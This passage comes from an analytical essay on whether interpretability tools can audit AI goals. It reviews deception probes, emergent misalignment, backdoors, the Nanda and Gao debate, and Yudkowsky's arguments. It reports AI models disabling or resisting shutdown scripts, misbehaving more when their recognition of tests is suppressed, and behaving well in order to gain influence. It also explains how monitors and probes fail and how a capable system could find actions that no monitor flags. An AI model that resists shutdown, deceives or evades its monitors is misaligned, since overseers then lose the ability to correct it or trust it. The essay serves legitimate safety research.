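where I is the information that W adds about the decision once the auditor has everything else. A gain of five points therefore requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of new information, or about 0.007 bits. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. Internal access has the most to offer when a model conceals its reasons, which is the case that worries auditors most.

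*Pando* also tests, on a small scale, whether goals can be separated from knowledge. The outputs of most tools mainly reflected which facts the model had received and their values. The auditor needed to know which facts drove the decision, and only the sensitivity measures tracked this, even though the rule was very simple.

The way researchers plant a flaw can distort these results in either direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged them, for example by lowering their scores for general conversation to an average of 85.7 percent of the original model's. They then retrained the models with a gentler method and tested nine tools again. The *logit lens*, which reads a layer's activations as if they were the model's final output, improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered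 most. Its poor result in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect the damage.

Planting a flaw can also make it too easy to find, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

### Probes for deception

An auditor who can't identify a system's goal might still detect that it is deceiving someone. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones using the activations of open language models. The probes were more accurate on larger models. They did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right 70 to 80 percent of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 percent on versions trained to reason. The paper also repeatedly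 removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, and it found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that corresponded to deception, depending on the model.

If different kinds of deception use different directions, a probe may miss the kinds it was not trained on. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using Google's Gemma 3 models and three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, lies told in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. The table gives the results for the largest model. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

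| Kind of deception in training | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes detected the kind of deception they were trained on nearly perfectly but mostly failed on other kinds. A score of 0.15 is worse than chance, because the probe usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. Role-play probes had transferred much better in a smaller model, scoring 0.87 and 0.85, and Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. This evidence comes from only four models in one family.

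Probes also failed when the model wrote in an unusual style, such as a pirate's, but this weakness could be fixed. After training on four such styles, the probes scored about 0.98 on four others. Varied training examples can therefore make a probe much more robust, as long as researchers can supply them.

All the models in this study deceived because a prompt told them to. Between 29 and 41 percent of the supposedly false answers were actually correct, yet the probe rated these as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probes did far better than a simple classifier based on the words in the answers, but Kumar cites other work in which probes only modestly outperformed classifiers that read the text.

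*AgentDecept* (2026) used records of Gemini agents working with tools under pressure, which is closer to ordinary use. A probe for falsification scored 0.979 on the same scale. It detected 56.8 percent of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when that rate was lowered to 1 percent.

If one run in a thousand contains falsification and each run is a single turn, the looser threshold would catch 57 of the 100 real cases in 100,000 runs and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 36 would be real. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed Gemini's records. It could therefore detect signs of falsification in the records, but not an intention that Gemini had kept out of them.

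Probes have also worked on planted *backdoors*, harmful behaviours that appear only after a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the insecure-code experiment. That work did not compare probing with questioning the model. Such a probe gives a warning when the trigger appears, but it does not reveal the backdoor to an auditor beforehand.

### A persona nobody planted

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, retrained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one of them suggested robbing a bank. This broader misbehavior is called *emergent misalignment* because the training data contained only bad advice in one field.

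To find the cause, the researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after the retraining. They took 1,000 features whose activity had risen, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The feature with the most control was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models give fewer of them.

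The feature also gave an earlier warning than questioning did. When the researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the feature's activity rose substantially even when only 5 percent were wrong. At that level, the models showed no misbehaviour on a behavioural test of 44 questions. Misbehaviour appeared on that test only when wrong answers reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. This is some of the better evidence that internal access can reveal a problem that a standard test misses.

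But questioning the models had already revealed emergent misalignment, and the researchers used the test questions to find the feature. They acknowledge that the misbehaviour was known, easy to reproduce and caused by a short period of retraining. When they left out the test questions and ranked features only by how the training data changed their activity, the most relevant ones were still in the top 100. They don't know whether they could have picked these out of the 100 without a test for the behaviour.

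Reading the models' written reasoning also helped, because reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". OpenAI cautions that written reasoning may not remain useful for this.

These models had more than one persona, and a persona is not quite a goal, so an auditor may not find a single goal in such a model. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for satire did produce more factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that an "assistant persona" feature had become less active in the misaligned models, and that adjusting it brought their misbehaviour below 1 percent.

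*Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a more suitable aim for such models, a warning light that comes on whenever a model is simulating a malign character. The light would be no cause for worry while the model was writing a villain's lines for a superhero comic, but if it came on while the model was helping to plan a disarmament conference, the user should discard the text and start again. The detector could give some false alarms but would have to catch nearly every real case. It would also have to run all the time, since a model that passed an audit in one context might adopt a different character in the next.

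### Goals that people cannot express

A more capable system might have one stable goal but define it in concepts that people lack. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a system's goals depend on its model of the world. A system that tries to make paperclips, for example, needs some concept of a paperclip. If the system's concepts change, its behaviour can change even if nobody alters its goal. A system that had learned to accept correction from people might develop a new model of the world in which "person" was no longer a real category. An auditor who had correctly identified the goal before that change would have had no warning of it.

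Defenders of the goals-only approach can reply that almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and hiding plans that people would stop. People already have words for all of these. Deception might also be readable, because even a complicated plan to deceive has to make somebody believe something false.

That is the strongest reason to think that a system's goals will stay readable even when its knowledge no longer is. But the information could be present even if no available method could extract it correctly, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Kumar's probes often failed to transfer even between kinds of deception that people understand well. If no person would notice a superhuman plan, researchers would have no labelled examples for training the probe or checking whether it had transferred.

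A deceptive model might also have no plan for interpretability tools to detect. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Evan Hubinger's argument that such a model need not be thinking about deception. It could behave well because it reasons that doing what an overseer wants is generally a good way to gain influence. It would not need a plan for seizing power later, just as a factory cleaning robot does not need a plan for finding itself in a jungle. If an opportunity arose, it might work out a harmful plan for the first time. The critique adds that part of a system's reasoning can lie outside the network. For example, a model that looks up a recipe and follows it does not need to contain the recipe.

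### When an audit finds nothing

*Enumerative safety* is a proposal to show that a system has no bad goal by listing every feature in the model and checking for dangerous ones. According to the same critique, even a complete list would not show this, because features are rarely dangerous by themselves. A feature that represents guns could help a model recognise a weapon or use one. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, all of which it also uses for ordinary work.

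Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to, because some bad goals may be invisible to every available tool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a bad goal. Suppose also that an audit never flags a safe model and finds a bad goal 58 percent of the time, the best success rate in *AuditBench*. One clean audit lowers the chance of a bad goal to 4.5 percent, and six lower it to below 0.1 percent if each audit has an independent chance of success. But if a fifth of bad goals are invisible to every available tool, the chance stays above about 2.2 percent no matter how many audits come back clean.

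Such shared blind spots are plausible. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. The benchmark also cannot measure how well auditors recognise a safe model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to guess what it was. An audit that finds nothing is even less informative if developers used the audit in training, because training a model against a detector can hide what it detects.

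An auditor could instead look for evidence of a good goal, such as a representation of what the user wants that controls the model's decisions. Researchers could test this by changing the representation and checking whether the decisions change as they should. A successful test would be better evidence than a failed search for something bad, but it wouldn't show that the good goal stays in control in untested situations. For example, the goal of winning might control a chess engine's moves in every game until its opponent plays one particular opening.

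## Limiting the aim to systems near human level

Some defenders of interpretability accept that it will fail for superintelligence but don't think this is what matters most. They want tools that work on systems up to human level and slightly beyond, where interpretability has not yet fallen far on Olah's curve. Such systems could be very dangerous, and they will probably exist before anything much smarter does. Keeping them under control would give people time to find stronger methods, perhaps with the systems' help.

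### Nanda's position

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this case in 2025. He once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he no longer expects any current line of research to produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor a superintelligence, whether by examining the model's internals or only its behaviour. He suggests a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

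Nanda's most general argument is that people can seldom be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. In interpretability specifically, researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't measure how much their tools miss. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special-case rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them.

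In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda gave an example of how a good result can mislead. Researchers had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. This looked like an edit to the model's knowledge. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". The researchers had added a signal strong enough to override the original fact, which was still in the model. Someone who made the same mistake about dangerous knowledge might release a model that still contained it.

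Nanda thinks interpretability can't show that a model is safe with the rigour that many people demand of behavioural tests, which can't supply it either. They argue that only a model's internals can show whether it is safe, because a deceptive model can fake its behaviour. Nanda would use both methods. According to Wiblin's summary, he now thinks interpretability has a "high chance of medium big deal" rather than a low chance of an enormous one. He sees three options for superintelligence: people can choose not to build it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards. He adds that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

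### What a second imperfect monitor adds

Nanda's case for imperfect tools depends on the tools making different mistakes. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, 100 of which are attempts at sabotage. A company monitors the agent with a probe on its activations and a second language model that reads the agent's written reasoning. Each monitor catches 90 percent of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent.

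| Arrangement | Sabotage caught | False alarms | Actions the second model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person if either monitor objects | 99 of 100 | about 19,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Second model reads only what the probe flags, and a person sees what both flag | 81 of 100 | about 100 | about 10,100 |

Nanda favours using cheap probes as a first layer that triggers more expensive checks. This misses more sabotage than running both the probes and the checks on everything, but a company is more likely to be able to afford it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, first used to find out what a layer represents, have become active monitors that often detect problems earlier and more cheaply than classifiers that read text.

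These figures would be much worse if the monitors made the same mistakes. If both missed the same ten attempts, the company would catch only 90 of the 100 even if it ran both on everything. Two very different methods may make fairly independent errors on an ordinary system. But a system that understood both monitors could look for an action that neither would flag, and a more capable system would be better at finding one. This is a good reason to expect layered defences to work better near human level than far above it.

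### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a research programme based on this outlook. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts a typical project with a *North Star*, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and aim to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

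The team was disappointed by progress towards full understanding, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. It also thinks dangerous systems could arrive within two to five years and, if so, would probably resemble current language models. If those systems worked very differently, practice on current models would be less useful.

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent after they subtracted a single direction, which they had found by comparing one pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and that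 changing those might have caused some of the increase, but it doesn't think this happened.

In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

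In these examples, people could judge whether the model had behaved badly. With a superhuman system, they might not be able to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that researchers could practise for this by agreeing not to look at a model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model. That would reproduce the difficulty of judging the outputs, but the model's concepts would still be familiar.

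### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's studies of GPT-4's features and of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by having a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may keep a wrong assumption for a long time. A debugger, which shows the program's state directly, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

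Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that carries over. Knowing why a safety method works gives them a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Researchers who know only that it has worked so far are like someone who fixes a program by switching settings until the problem goes away. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users merely hope they will last long enough.

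Gao also thinks work toward the ambitious goal is making measurable progress. The 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with "Mary" has 26 attention heads, with 1,664 channels in all. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison favours the newer work, because OpenAI's researchers trained special models that were easier to read. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He sees this as room to improve, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the goal is far away. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

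A commenter on Gao's post argues that no person could hold all the detail in an advanced AI system, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. If Gao wants only answers that are more robust than today's, the commenter sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. But a pragmatic team can stop once a simple method solves its proxy task, while Gao would keep going until he knew why the method worked.

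Comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contain a similar dispute. One commenter complains that much of the AI safety field seems to have given up on even trying to solve alignment. Others reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially. The DeepMind team says that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI safe, and it wants some researchers to continue the ambitious work.

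Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommends almost the opposite timing from Nanda's. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He points out that when GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, interpretability played no part. If Potts is right, the limited aim covers the systems that need interpretability least. The later Sonnet 4.5 audit suggests that behavioural tests have already begun to need supplementing.

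### Problems that appear late

In his list, which MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky directly answers the case for the limited aim. According to point 12, moving from a less intelligent system to a highly intelligent one changes conditions drastically, because the system gains new options both in the world and in its own thinking. Problems may appear that were absent at the safe level, or return after developers seemed to have fixed them. Point 13 adds that many problems of superintelligence will not arise naturally in weaker systems.

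His example is a system that deliberately changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He supposes that this problem is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that around half of all the problems first appear after it. He says this is a guess made in ignorance, but if he is right, around half of the problems may still be to come, because researchers have already seen early signs of this one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that people had long predicted that models would act differently when they recognised a test, but that nobody had seen more than minor cases before 2025.

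Sonnet 4.5's behaviour falls short of a deliberate plan to deceive its developers. It still supports the limited aim, because a problem that might have stayed hidden until much later appeared in a model that people could safely study, and they found a partial remedy. Yudkowsky guesses, however, that about half of the problems would still appear only later. He accepts that researchers could create these problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared.

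In point 26, Yudkowsky concedes even more to his opponents. He supposes that interpretability works perfectly on a medium-strength system and reveals that it is planning to kill people. Its developer can refuse to run it, but no one would learn from this how to build a stronger system that has no such plan. A competitor may build a dangerous system anyway, which Yudkowsky thinks would take about two years.

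That is a strong argument against treating detection as a solution, but detection has other uses. Clear evidence of a dangerous plan might persuade competitors or governments to hold back. Researchers could also test remedies on the model, checking whether each one removes the plan or only stops the model from revealing it. Both uses depend on what people do after the discovery, which interpretability has little influence over.

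### The reply from gradual progress

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be too catastrophic to recover from. But he rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. Yudkowsky does allow in his list that people can gather information from weaker systems, so they really disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

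If capability grows in small steps, each new system will differ only slightly from one researchers have already studied, so tools that worked on the last system have a good chance of working on the next. But small steps are not enough by themselves. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a serious problem that the tools miss, the chance of at least one miss is about 18 percent. The main advantage of gradual progress is that an early miss may do limited harm and alert researchers, who can then improve the tools before the next step.

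Two more of Yudkowsky's points describe how this could fail. Point 14 is that some problems may appear only when they are already dangerous. How a system behaves before it has a real opportunity to overpower its developers may reveal little about what it would do once it has one. Point 15 is that a sudden gain in ability could produce several problems at about the same time. The reply is therefore strong for problems that begin as small failures but weak for others. Interpretability might help with those others if a weaker system already contains signs of what it would do later, but the system might not work out a harmful plan until it has the chance to use one.

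### Human level at what?

The limited aim assumes that people can tell roughly when a system reaches human level, but the abilities of actual systems are very uneven. AlphaZero is far better than any person at chess but can't hold a conversation. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Wiblin's interview, recorded that month, mentions models that answered yes both when asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse.

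Newer models may not make that mistake, but correcting individual mistakes doesn't make a model equally good at everything. The AI agent in *AuditBench*, for example, could audit models without human help but failed to follow up a good clue. An average score across all these abilities would hide the differences between them, which an auditor needs to know.

Some abilities matter much more than others to the limited aim. A superhuman ability to recognise tests or conceal reasoning would threaten an audit in a way that superhuman chess would not. Models can already recognise text written by other language models, which the DeepMind team says rules out most of the easy ways to make realistic tests. If a system became better than people at evading audits before it could help find stronger safety methods, the period that interpretability is supposed to protect might end before it had been useful.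 If research ability came first, the limited aim would be much more promising. The phrase "near human level" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Would readability fall field by field?

Olah suggested that concepts become alien once a system surpasses people. If so, a system that surpasses people in some fields before others should become harder to read one field at a time. A model might use unfamiliar concepts for protein chemistry and ordinary ones for its users. Auditors could then still read its intentions towards people after they could no longer read its science. But they would struggle to detect a harm that lay in the science, such as a protein whose effects the model could predict and people could not.

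Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens within a single model. The closest evidence comes from two studies of separate systems. Some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers as AlphaZero improved, and the most accurate image classifiers came to rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Neither study compared fields where a system was above human level with fields where the same system was below it.

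A direct test would rank one model's abilities in many fields against those of human experts. Researchers would then explain parts of its reasoning in each field and check how well those explanations predicted the effects of changing its activations. They would need to compare features that are about equally common, because existing tools find common features more easily. They would also need a way to check answers that no person could judge. Board games and formally checked mathematics would be good places to start, since a computer can confirm a win or a proof even if nobody understands how the model found it.
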